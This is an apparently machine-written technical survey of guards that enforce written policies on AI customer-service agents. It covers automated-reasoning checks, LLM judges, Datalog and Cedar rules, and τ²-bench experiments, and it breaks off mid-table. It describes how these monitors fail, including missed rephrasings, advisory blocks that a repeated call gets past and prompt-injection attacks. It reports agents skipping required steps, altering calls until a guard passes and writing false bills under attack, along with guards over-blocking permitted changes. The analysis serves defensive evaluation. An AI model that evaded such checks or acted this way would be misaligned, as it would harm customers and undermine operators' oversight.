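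Users can write test questions and answers, each with the verdict they expect. The software can also generate test scenarios from the rules with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. No language model translates these scenarios, so if an expert disagrees with the verdict on one, the error must be in the rules.

At run time, three language models separately translate the customer's question and the assistant's reply into premises and conclusions. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so two differently written formulas can still count as the same. By default all three must agree, and otherwise the system reports an ambiguous translation. The solver then tests each claim against the policy's rules and returns one of these findings:

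- Valid: the rules and the premises together prove the conclusion.
- Invalid: they prove the opposite.
- Satisfiable: the conclusion could be true or false, depending on facts that the text does not state.
- Impossible: the premises contradict the rules.

Two further findings cover text that the models cannot translate and text that is too complex to process.

If the customer writes that she bought a non-refundable ticket three days ago and the assistant says she cannot have a refund, the finding should be Valid. If the assistant instead promises a refund within thirty days, the finding should be Invalid. If nobody mentioned the fare type, the finding for the refusal would be Satisfiable, with one scenario where the refusal is right and one where it is wrong.

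An and colleagues illustrate the solver's strength with a park's admission rules. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot says that this is not enough. With the ordinary senior discount she would owe $35.75. But the park sells $15 of admission credit for $9, and although using the credit shrinks her discount, her total falls to $35.34. The solver found this case and returned Satisfiable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, when tried as judges, both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

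### The test behind the 99 percent

An and colleagues report that the system "exceeds 99% soundness", by which they mean that it wrongly declares a statement Valid in fewer than 1% of all decisions. In logic, a sound proof system never proves anything false, but here soundness is a measured rate.

For the test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They took 391 labelled question-answer pairs on 59 documents and mechanically made incorrect versions by dropping a necessary condition, reversing a conclusion or merging contradictory answers. This gave 563 items, 377 valid and 186 invalid. Software built the rules for every document, and nobody corrected them by hand. Because language models' outputs vary, they ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions.

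The system wrongly approved a statement in 10 of 1,689 decisions, so its soundness, the share of decisions without a wrong approval, was 99.4 percent. It confirmed the statement in 169 of the 1,131 decisions about valid statements, a recall of 14.9 percent.

As An and colleagues acknowledge, the soundness figure should be read alongside recall. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 percent on soundness, and one that approved everything would score 67 percent on this test because two thirds of the statements were valid. An employee who relies on a Valid verdict would care more about precision, the share of approvals that are correct. Precision was 169 of 179, or 94.4 percent, so about one approval in eighteen was wrong.

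An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that their customers run thousands of conversations a day and want to estimate how likely any request is to receive a wrong approval. Operators can reasonably want that estimate, but it depends on how many wrong statements the assistant makes and how often the checker approves anything, and both may differ between an airline and the test.

Much of the result comes from requiring three translations to agree. With a single translation, the system made 27 wrong approvals and 317 correct ones. When three had to agree, it made 10 wrong approvals and 169 correct ones. An ensemble of three language-model judges, without a solver, made 30 wrong approvals and 366 correct ones. The logic-based system was much more cautious than the judges, but its approvals were only slightly more reliable, with 94.4 percent correct compared with 92.4 percent for the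 judges.

When the checker cannot confirm a reply, the application can pass the solver's explanation back to the assistant, which then revises its answer. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9 to 46 percent. The checker judged the revised answers, so this does not establish that they were correct. A better test used 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. After up to ten rounds, only one of these questions ended with a Valid answer, compared with nine when the ensemble of judges did the checking and all 14 with three other methods.

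Human review of the rules also helped. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues compared an uncorrected translation with one that reviewers had revised over several hours. On 62 test statements, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. The reviewers had also used some of those statements during the revision. Only 18 of the 62 were not valid and could have been wrongly approved, so the absence of wrong approvals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 percent.

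The study also gives an example of an error that reviewers find. The policy opens by saying that a passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, and later lists exceptions such as denied boarding. The software had turned the opening statement into an absolute rule, so when the correct answer for a passenger whom the airline had refused to board was checked, the result was Impossible.

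Other problems came from the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not specify whether a passenger who travelled anyway still qualifies. A translator has to choose one reading, and only the airline can say which one it meant.

An and colleagues caution that their mechanically altered answers may differ from the errors assistants actually make. They also put the average delay per check at 5 to 15 seconds, which customers would notice in a chat.

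### What a Valid result leaves out

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a Valid result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the result can be Valid without any mistake by the solver, because the solver's input leaves out the word "fake".

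The same thing can happen with clause 1, because the solver takes its premises from the text it receives. If a customer says she booked this morning and the assistant replies that she can have a refund, the claim and the reply together satisfy the rule, although the booking record shows that she booked three days ago. To prevent this, the airline would have to add the real booking time to the text or separately check her claim against its records. AWS warns that the checks validate exactly what an application sends them and do not detect prompt injection, in which planted text manipulates the model.

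The checks also only return findings and explanations. The application's code has to determine whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the customer a question. If an airline turns on the checks and writes no code to act on the findings, it will have a record of its Invalid replies, but customers will still receive them.

### Coverage and fidelity in other translations

Kang and colleagues carried out the most direct audit of a translated policy. Their verifier uses a checklist for each tool. A language model writes the checklists from the policy, and a second model pass reviews them. The human authors then compared all 48 checklist items with the policy and all 43 policy requirements with the checklists, and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

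They found that 34 of the 43 requirements appeared exactly in the checklist, eight appeared partly and one was missing. The missing requirement forbids changing cabin after the passenger has flown any part of the trip. The cabin rule from the worked example appeared only partly, because the checklist left out the half about refunding a downgrade. Two of the checklist's 48 items had no basis in the policy, and three others were stricter than the policy.

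The checklist also listed three free bags for gold members in business class, a misreading of the policy, which allows four. A check that enforced the checklist would charge these customers $50 for a fourth bag that should be free. The model pass that reviewed the checklist caught none of these errors. Kang and colleagues observe that agreement between two language models is not independent validation, and their audit supports this.

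That policy is short and was written for software agents to follow. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) covers broader documents: articles of the EU AI Act, a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US health-privacy rule and Microsoft's responsible-AI standard. Two people independently extracted rules from each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues then compared their language-model pipeline's output with these rules.

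Coverage ranged from 55 percent for the AI Act to 76 percent for the privacy rule. A passage counted as covered if the pipeline produced at least one rule citing it, regardless of the rule's content. The fidelity measure compared fields such as the rule's conditions, exceptions and required evidence. Average similarity was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a language model scored most of the fields. In a separate comparison, one model reached 94 percent coverage but a similarity of only 0.39.

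Both different wording and wrong meaning can lower these scores, so they are not error rates. Still, they fit poorly with the claim in the paper's abstract that the generated rules closely match human ones. The people did not fully agree with each other either, scoring 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but only about 0.63 on whom the rule applied to, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

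Datla and colleagues also had a language model decide how each rule could be tested. Of 427 distinct rules, it classed 58.8 percent as testable in some way, and only 50 as testable by inspecting an assistant's inputs and outputs. None of the 51 rules from the AI Act was among those 50. For a company that wants a guardrail layer to make it compliant with a regulation, that may be the study's most important result, although it rests on a model's classification. Many AI Act rules concern the organization's own conduct, such as keeping records that explain why it needed sensitive data, which no check on a conversation could verify.

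Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a synthetic policy of 88 rules for medical-records agents into Cedar, a language for authorization rules. They don't report how many of the 88 became checks. Hong and colleagues had earlier written the policy with a language model's help and coded 23 of its rules by hand. In the 2026 pipeline, one model writes Cedar rules, Cedar's tools reject syntax errors and contradictions, and other models judge whether the rules match the policy text.

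Mondl and colleagues say that their rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23, and their main evidence is how often the rules block recorded agent runs. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, 84 runs tried to write to a patient's record, and Cedar blocked 79 of them. The block rate doesn't show whether the agents were constantly breaking the policy or the translated rules forbid things the policy allows. A model had copied some of the blocking rules from the earlier project's code rather than deriving them from the policy.

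Cedar also limits what the rules can express. It keeps no state between requests, and it can deny a tool call but not a sentence in a reply. Of the requirement types in the table, it suits those about arguments and records. For requirements about order or dialogue, other software must supply the facts.

### Conversational conditions in formal rules

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that can enforce rules about the order of events. FORGE, which Kang and colleagues call PCAS, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events could have influenced others. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logic language for databases, so a rule can require, for example, that an approval appear in the history leading to an action.

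They state that a language model's translation into Datalog carries no formal guarantee, and they describe two checks to run before deployment. One looks for requirements that no rule represents, and the other looks for rules that the source text does not justify. Their experiments measure how agents perform under the finished rules, not how many errors these checks find.

Two of the airline rules they print depend on recognising what a customer said. One blocks a cancellation if the agent has looked up the reservation, the customer gave a reason that counts as her own error, and no other ground for cancelling applies. The other blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags. In the published airline policy, the predicates that detect the reason and the request use the keyword search already mentioned.

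When the keyword search misses a phrase, one rule wrongly blocks an action and the other wrongly allows one, because Datalog treats anything it cannot establish as false. If a customer says "can you add my suitcase?" and no keyword matches, the system concludes that she did not ask for bags and blocks the booking. If a customer who booked by accident calls it a "change of plans", and the list for customer errors does not include that phrase, the condition for blocking is false and this rule allows the cancellation. Palumbo and colleagues use this rewording in one of their test scenarios.

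Whoever writes the rule therefore also decides what happens when the software misunderstands the customer. Blocking by default suits clause 2, because if the software fails to recognise a "yes", the customer only has to answer the question again.

Datalog rules can also call a language model in place of a keyword search. In another case study, Palumbo and colleagues protect a user's private calendar with a rule that has a model decide whether a message reveals why the user is unavailable. The airline could similarly write clause 3 as a rule that blocks any reply the model classes as misleading. The logic around the model would be exact, but the rule would still depend on the model's judgment, and Palumbo and colleagues note that a single missed phrase in their example is a privacy breach.

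## Experiments on agents with and without enforced rules

Coverage and fidelity describe rules before anyone runs them. Four papers from 2026 compared agents with and without enforced rules, all on τ²-bench, the customer-service test environment with the 43-requirement airline policy.

### How τ²-bench scores an agent

Each τ²-bench task is a conversation between two language models. One acts as the agent and has tools for reading and changing a database, with the company's policy in its system prompt. The other plays a customer and follows written instructions about what that customer wants. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. An agent passes a task if the database ends in the correct state and the conversation meets a list of conditions.

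In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent has to refuse. In the others the customer is entitled to a change, and the agent has to make it after the required steps. A guard that blocked every change would do very well on the refusal tasks and fail all the rest.

Language models vary from run to run, so researchers repeat each task. PASS¹ is the average success rate of a single run, and PASS⁴ is the share of tasks that the agent completes in all four trials. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 had a PASS¹ of 64 percent and a PASS⁴ of 46 percent on the airline tasks. If it had the same 64 percent chance of success on every task, its PASS⁴ would have been only 17 percent (0.64⁴). The actual figure was higher because the agent failed some tasks repeatedly and completed others every time.

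### PolicyGuard and ToolGuard on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks (24 refusal tasks and 26 action tasks) with three models as the agent. In the PolicyGuard runs, the agent's model also judged each proposed booking change, so a stronger judge cannot explain any gain. They also reran ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python checks on tool calls.

The table gives PASS⁴. The numbers in brackets are the refusal tasks and the action tasks that the agent completed in all four trials.

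| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% (18 + 5) | 52% (21 + 5) | 58% (24 + 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% (23 + 13) | 58% (24 + 5) | 78% (24 + 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% (18 + 6) | 44% (19 + 3) | 60% (24 + 6) |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every refusal task in every trial. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini, the whole gain came from refusals. GPT 5.4 reliably completed only five of the 26 permitted changes, the same number as without a guard.

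ToolGuard also improved refusals with every model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer reliably completed eight of the 13 action tasks that it had reliably completed without ToolGuard. ToolGuard blocked 514 of the 679 changes that the three agents attempted on the action tasks, while PolicyGuard blocked 352 of 784. Some of those blocks were probably right at the time, because an agent may attempt a change before the customer has confirmed it.

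The two systems differ more in what happens after they block an action. ToolGuard can look up booking records, but the version that Kang and colleagues ran did not receive the conversation, so it could not check whether the customer had agreed or the agent had offered insurance. It returned a fixed error message, and the agents often retried with different arguments. PolicyGuard's message identified the missing step, which the agent could then carry out. In 200 conversations, GPT 5.4 executed 146 changes without a guard, 125 with PolicyGuard and 60 with ToolGuard.

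A competitor ran this comparison, and its account of ToolGuard is not entirely consistent. In a later paper, *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) write that ToolGuard can use conversation history. The over-blocking may therefore come from the airline checks they ran and not from ToolGuard's design.

ToolGuard's result for GPT 5.4 also shows that PASS⁴ can rise while the average success rate falls. The average fell from 64 to 57.5 percent, but PASS⁴ rose because the code blocked the same things in every trial, which made the agent's results more consistent. An airline that cared about the average customer would have been better off without the guard.

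### Taking away the judge's inputs

When Kang and colleagues withheld the dialogue from their judge, it blocked every legitimate change, but its PASS⁴ on refusal tasks rose from 92 to 96 percent. An evaluation that counted only violations would therefore have ranked this version above the one that saw the dialogue. The experiment used the version of PolicyGuard that reads the policy text without a checklist. Even with the dialogue, GPT 5.4 reliably completed only two action tasks under this version, compared with five without a guard.

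They then gave the judge the dialogue and the generated checklist but removed the policy text. Refusals stayed perfect, while average success on action tasks fell from 44 to 29 percent and the share of blocked changes rose from 44 to 60 percent. Without the policy text, the judge could no longer mark a checklist item as not applicable to the case at hand and had to enforce each item as written, including those stricter than the policy.

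The remaining comparison removed the separate judge and had GPT 5.4 review its own proposed change with the same policy and checklist. Its PASS⁴ was 50 percent, against 46 percent with no review and 58 percent with PolicyGuard, so self-review achieved about a third of PolicyGuard's gain. Kang and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction and only one model, so a better self-review prompt might do more.

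### Which differences are uncertain

On 50 tasks, a gain of 12 points is six tasks. The 95 percent interval for PolicyGuard's gain over no guard is 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only three tasks, so Kang and colleagues ran four more trials for each condition. They report an average gain of 4 points in single-run success, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5.

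Pooling the three models gives a clearer result. PolicyGuard's agents passed 20 tasks that the unguarded agents failed, and failed five that the unguarded agents passed (p = 0.003). On refusal tasks, they passed 13 that the unguarded agents failed, and failed none that the unguarded agents passed. On action tasks, the counts were seven and five, which is compatible with no effect. Pooling adds runs but no new situations, because all three models faced the same 50 tasks.

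PolicyGuard's advantage over ToolGuard is also uncertain for GPT 5.4, where the interval runs from −4 to 16 points, but it is well established for the other two models. The checklist's contribution beyond the plain policy text is clear only for GPT 5.4.

### Errors that the task score hides

An agent can pass a task even when the guard fails. In one refusal task, the agent told the judge that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The judge allowed the change, but the booking software rejected the payment because the balance was too low. The database never changed, so the agent passed the task in all four trials. In another task, the judge accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed on the requested date, but the software could not find it. These were the only two violating calls that PolicyGuard's judge allowed on the refusal tasks. The first would have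 gone through at an airline whose software did not check balances.

The judge's wrongful rejections caused more tasks to fail than its wrongful approvals did. Gemini's judge rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not replied with the literal word "yes". Gemini passed that task in all four trials without a guard, but only once with PolicyGuard.

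An agent can also reach the right result while skipping a required step, for example by cancelling a reservation without first looking it up. On the action tasks, 34 percent of the changes that unguarded GPT 5.4 executed had skipped a required look-up. Among the changes that PolicyGuard's judge let through, the figure was 29 percent. PolicyGuard reduced the rate much more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 15 to 4 percent. With ToolGuard the rate rose for every model, apparently because agents kept altering the call until it passed.

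### When the policy is a procedure

PolicyGuard barely improved results outside the airline domain. With GPT 5.4, PASS⁴ rose from 59.6 to 60.5 percent in retail and from 19.3 to 20.2 percent in telecom, which is one extra task out of 114 in each. Kang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method transfers, but a one-task difference could easily be chance.

In telecom, many of the fixes happen on the customer's own phone. For example, the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, waits for an answer and checks the service again. The agent may make no calls that change anything during such a task, so a check on those calls never runs. Kang and colleagues count 27 of 50 telecom requirements as steps that depend on the outcome of an earlier step, compared with two of 43 airline requirements and one of 28 in retail.

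PolicyGuide, published in August 2026, uses a language model to turn a policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, before the agent replies, a verifier model checks how far each open request has moved through the graph and gives the agent the next missing step. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the agent completed 70 of 114 telecom tasks (61 percent) in all four trials, up from 22 (19 percent).

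PolicyGuide scored 62 percent on airline tasks and 61 percent on retail tasks, and neither result differs significantly from PolicyGuard's. In the airline domain, PolicyGuide's agent reliably completed nine action tasks, compared with five for PolicyGuard's, but it passed 22 of the 24 refusal tasks, while PolicyGuard's passed all of them.

PolicyGuide also enforces less. It blocks the first unauthorized change after a customer message, sends the agent a correction, and then stops blocking until the customer writes again. If the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. If the verifier crashes, the agent carries on without it. Kang and colleagues call this mode advisory. It can make violations less frequent but cannot rule them out.

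They also tested whether agents followed the telecom procedure, not only whether the phone worked at the end. Two of them separately listed the required steps in order for each of 40 tasks, then reconciled their lists. Of 160 unguarded runs, 17.5 percent reached the right outcome with every required step in order. The rate was 13.1 percent with PolicyGuard and 56.2 percent with PolicyGuide. Among the unguarded runs that reached the right outcome, only 35 percent had followed the whole procedure, so a telecom company that measured compliance by solved problems would greatly overestimate it.

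Giving the agent the graph was not enough. When GPT 5.4 had the whole graph in its system prompt but no verifier, its PASS⁴ on 40 retail tasks fell from 57.5 to 35 percent. In telecom it rose from 25 to 32.5 percent, compared with 67.5 percent with the verifier. The verifier costs $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and makes conversations take more than five times as long.

### Formal rules and a second opinion from a judge

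*LEANGUARD* tested its formal rules with five Qwen language models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on all 278 τ²-bench tasks. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that only reported that a call had not run, and once with a guard that also named the violated rule and gave a hint.

Unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number could be higher, because replaying the conversations through the rules could not settle whether customers had consented. Guarded agents executed no forbidden calls. This result was guaranteed if the software worked, because the guard runs only the calls its rules allow and violations were counted using the same rules. It confirms that the implementation behaves as designed, but does not measure compliance with the parts of the policy outside the rules.

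For those, *LEANGUARD* used a model judge that compared each conversation with the full written policy. The judge flagged a violation in 9.7 percent of conversations without a guard, 5.6 percent with the bare guard and 6.5 percent with the guard and feedback. The drop from 9.7 to 6.5 percent is probably not due to chance (p = 0.002), but the difference between the two guarded versions could be.

The formal rules had allowed all 182 flagged calls in the guarded agents' flagged conversations. For 69 of these calls, the formal policy had no matching rule. Some of the 69 point to real gaps. An audit of the conversations with feedback found agents that transferred customers to a human too early, exceeded a cumulative limit on extra data, or did not collect all the items before an exchange. Others of the 69 concerned matters that the written policy does not regulate either, such as the order in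 which the agent handled a customer's requests.

Another 108 flagged calls fell under rules that *LEANGUARD* does have, and in these either the guard or the judge was wrong. In 71, the guard had a recorded confirmation, but the judge, which read only the dialogue, did not find that the customer had agreed. Some of those records were faulty. In the other 37, the guard had used facts that the judge never received. For example, the audit found 18 cases in which the judge flagged turning on roaming although the customer's line was abroad. The remaining five flagged calls changed nothing.

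The judge's figures are therefore rough. It flags some compliant calls, and the audit covered only conversations it had flagged, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. It was also the largest of the five models tested, so some of the conversations it graded were its own. The 6.5 percent figure shows that an application can follow all its encoded rules and still violate the policy it was meant to follow, but it does not measure how many violations formal rules miss.

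Enforcement modestly reduced task success, from 72.7 percent without a guard to 68.9 percent with bare denials (p = 0.007) and 70.9 percent with feedback, though the drop with feedback could be due to chance. The loss came from retail, where success fell by about 8 points even with feedback, while airline and telecom success rose slightly. Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement and retried successfully. They still recovered only 48 of 526 denied actions, and many of the others could not be legitimately repaired because the policy did not allow them.

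*LEANGUARD* also ran two other guards on the same tasks and scored them with its own rules. ToolSafe uses a trained guard model, and Progent limits an agent's privileges. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0 percent of unguarded conversations, 1.6 percent with ToolSafe and 2.6 percent with Progent. Neither guard's rate differs significantly from the unguarded rate. *LEANGUARD*'s own rate was zero, but that is not a fair measure of how much better it is, because it was scored with its own rules.

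### Sixteen compiled denial rules

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (September 2026) provides the clearest test of how much simple rules add. It describes a gate with 16 denial rules, which a language model wrote from the τ²-bench airline policy in a single call. The gate checks each proposed change against the rules and the current database. The rules gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written cases, failing only to enforce the ban on paying for a flight change with a travel certificate.

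The researchers ran the 50 airline tasks twice with the gate and twice without it, using Qwen3-235B as both agent and customer. PASS¹ was 39 percent without the gate and 54 percent with it, and the 95 percent interval for the gain was 4 to 26 points. The share of tasks that the agent completed in both trials rose from 26 to 44 percent. The gate blocked 33 calls in 24 of 100 conversations, and 14 of them were cancellations that the policy did not permit.

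The share of conversations with a wrongful write, meaning a database change that is not in the benchmark's reference solution for the task, also fell from 54 to 35 percent. No executed change broke any of the 16 rules, so the rules permitted the remaining wrongful writes. These included valid changes that the customer had not asked for and changes with the wrong details. For example, a rule against certain cancellations does not prevent an agent from cancelling the wrong reservation if the airline allows that reservation to be cancelled.

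Showing the agent the relevant facts without enforcing any rules worked nearly as well as the gate. PASS¹ was 52 percent when each look-up included a summary of the booking's cabin, age and insurance, and 49 percent when the agent got a warning it could override, compared with 54 percent for the gate. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the figures, so the runs do not show that refusing calls helped the tasks more than informing the agent did. An airline that wants to prevent all forbidden cancellations still needs to refuse the calls, since an agent can ignore the information it is shown.

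The gate changed nothing for a different agent, Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. The rules could have caught something in only 3.5 percent of its conversations. Similarly, in the PolicyGuard experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 23 of 24 refusal tasks unaided and improved the least.

In the paper's own test environment, enforcement did harm when requests were reworded. Agents there carry out project steps that a user requests out of order, and a gate refuses any step that is blocked, cancelled or already done. With standard wording, the version with the gate completed all 64 projects correctly. After another model reworded all the requests, the figure fell to 78 percent, because the component that matches a request to a project step sometimes chose the wrong step and the agent obeyed the resulting instruction. The versions that only showed text to the agent did not get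 significantly worse.

On PM-Bench, which tests whether models remember to act on intentions at the right moment, a gate enforced a model's judgement about whether an action was due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63 percent with no help and 55 percent with the gate, which refused about 22 choices per run, including 17 that were correct. A gate on misleading replies would be similar, since it would rely on a model's reading of free text to decide what to block.

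### The price of a read-only agent

*LEANGUARD*'s second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attacks. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction comes in the user's own request, and in an indirect attack, it sits in content that the agent reads. *LEANGUARD* covered seven of the benchmark's 14 domains and gave the agents permission to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything.

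With the guard, the success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent for direct attacks, from 22.3 to 3.8 percent for indirect attacks, and from 53.1 to 12.5 percent for ordinary tasks. The guarded agents completed no ordinary tasks in travel, finance or legal work, because bookings, trades and case notes all change a record.

Telecom was the exception: its ordinary tasks rarely need a change, and their success rate stayed at 75 percent while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. So the loss elsewhere came mainly from the choice of permissions. Of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents solved only without the guard, 810 first failed on a change that nobody had authorized. Another 992 were medical tasks in which the guard denied the patient's registration, so every later step failed. Outside the medical domain, the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 60.2 to 24.3 percent.

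The attack figures depend on the same choice. An agent that cannot change anything resists most attacks that need a change. A realistic deployment has to permit some bookings and would probably have let more attacks through. According to the paper, the zero attack rates in these domains overstate the protection. The rates also exclude conversations that the benchmark could not score, about 10 percent of the unguarded runs and 14 percent of the guarded ones.

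In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard allowed no changes to records. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for a traveller's passport details under a false pretext. For customer service and travel attacks scored only on the agent's reply, the success rate fell from 41.0 to 30.2 percent. Our airline's third clause, on misleading customers, also concerns what the agent writes.

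### What simulated customers and small task sets leave open

GPT 4.1, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3-235B simulated the customers, depending on the paper. They all wrote English and followed instructions. A real customer may misunderstand the fare rules, lose patience halfway through, or agree to one part of a proposal without noticing the rest. A check that recognizes a simulated customer's consent may do worse with a real customer's, and none of the four papers tests this. Success rates are also not comparable across papers, because the simulators and agents differ.

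Half of the airline tasks require a refusal, compared with only seven of 114 retail tasks, and the overall results depend heavily on this proportion. If 6 percent of an airline's requests required a refusal, as in retail, and everything else stayed as in the PolicyGuard runs, GPT 5.4's gain of 12 points would shrink to about 1.5. With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed five action tasks instead of 13, and its loss would more than double at the 6 percent rate. No airline has published the proportion of its requests that require a refusal.

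PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, two papers by the same researchers, classify the telecom tasks differently. The first counts 88 of the 114 tasks as refusals, and the second counts 43. The unguarded agent's overall scores are identical in the two papers, but its PASS⁴ on "refusal tasks" is 9 percent in one and 44 percent in the other.

The benchmark's reference solutions can also contradict the policy. The airline policy forbids cancelling a trip once the passenger has flown part of it. The compiled rules in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* originally enforced this, but the researchers removed the rule because the reference solutions contradict it. A guard that followed the written policy would have scored lower. Adjusting rules to match the reference solutions also makes the rules look better on this benchmark than they would on an untested policy.

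Fifty tasks are enough to detect the effect of a guard that stops violations in a third of conversations, but far too few to measure a violation that happens once in ten thousand refunds. τ²-bench scores each conversation separately, so none of these results measure compliance with the airline's fourth clause, on equal treatment.

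## Error rates and the violations that remain

To predict how many violations will get past a guard in a month of real traffic, an airline needs the guard's miss rate and false alarm rate, which benchmarks measure. It also needs the base rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant would break the policy if nothing stopped it. The base rate depends on the assistant and its customers, so no guard benchmark can measure it.

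### From rates to counts

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and would break the policy in 1 percent of them, and the guard has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent. The guard stops 900 of the 1,000 violations and lets 100 through. It also blocks 1,980 of the 99,000 compliant conversations, so only about 31 percent of its 2,880 blocks stop a real violation.

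The residual failure probability is the chance that a violation still occurs with the check in place. For a single check, it is the base rate times the miss rate:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

One conversation in a thousand still contains a violation. To meet a limit of one in ten thousand, a manager would need a guard that misses a tenth as many violations, or an assistant that attempts a tenth as many.

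The share of blocks that are correct (the precision) depends on all three numbers. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, it is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table applies the same guard to 100,000 conversations at four base rates.

| Base rate | Violations without a guard | Violations that remain | Compliant conversations blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
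|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Nearly all conversations are compliant in every row, so the number of wrongly blocked customers hardly changes, but the number of real violations among the blocks does. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, an employee who reviews the blocks reads about 23 for each real violation. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent.

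If the airline switches to a more careful model, the base rate of violations falls and the application becomes safer, but a larger share of the guard's blocks are mistaken. A manager who looked only at the blocks might conclude that the guard had broken.

At a base rate of 1 percent, a stricter setting that lowers the miss rate by one percentage point and raises the false alarm rate by one point prevents ten more violations a month and blocks 990 more customers who did nothing wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on the clause. The airline might accept it for a rule whose violation makes a customer lose her seat, but refuse it for clause 1, where a violation costs the price of one ticket.

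### One set of court rules, nineteen guards

Guards perform very differently on the same rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on rules from more than 150 published policies in eight domains, including law, finance and human resources. (A different group built PolicyGuard.) Language models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule. Another prompt then turned each example into a compliant one with as few edits as possible, so the safe examples look much like the unsafe ones.

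The law domain covers misuse of AI in legal work, such as forging documents and fabricating evidence. The table gives results for seven of the guards on rules from the US National Center for State Courts. In the "request" columns the guard judges only what the user wrote, and in the "conversation" columns it also gets the model's reply.

| Guard | Miss rate, request | False alarm rate, request | Miss rate, conversation | False alarm rate, conversation |
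|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 14.6% | 93.5% | 18.1% | 98.5% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 22.6% | 14.6% | 98.5% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 24.1% | 3.5% | 26.1% | 2.5% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 34.7% | 0.5% | 55.8% | 0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 59.3% | 1.0% | 26.6% | 58.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.3% | 8.0% | 58.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 94.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

False alarm rates on requests run from 0 to 93.5 percent. Llama Guard 2 has the lowest miss rate in the table only because it blocks almost everything. Its miss and false alarm rates add up to more than 100 percent, so on these rules it does worse than blocking at random. Llama Guard 1 makes no false alarms but catches almost nothing, so either guard can look good if only one of its rates is reported.

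Some guards perform very differently when they are given the reply as well as the request. Granite Guardian goes from catching most violations to missing nearly all of them, and Aegis Defensive's false alarm rate rises from 1 percent to 58 percent. Some of Granite Guardian's misses may not be real errors, since a guard that judges the reply could reasonably pass a cautious answer to a bad request. But an airline that chose a guard by its request scores and then used it on whole conversations would not have known to expect these changes.

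These guards probably did poorly because most were not built for such rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafePyramid* that guards typically sort text into a fixed set of risk categories learned in training. The misuse of AI in court filings is probably not one of those categories. The same guards do much better on familiar subjects. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught 55 percent of the violations in the messaging part of the benchmark but 4 percent of those based on the EU AI Act.

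### Cloud platforms' own filters

Commercial filters show a similar spread on more ordinary material. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers put the same language model behind all three, turned every filter to its strictest setting, and finished testing before 10 March 2025. They tested the filters on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones.

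| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocks that would be correct if 1% of prompts were malicious |
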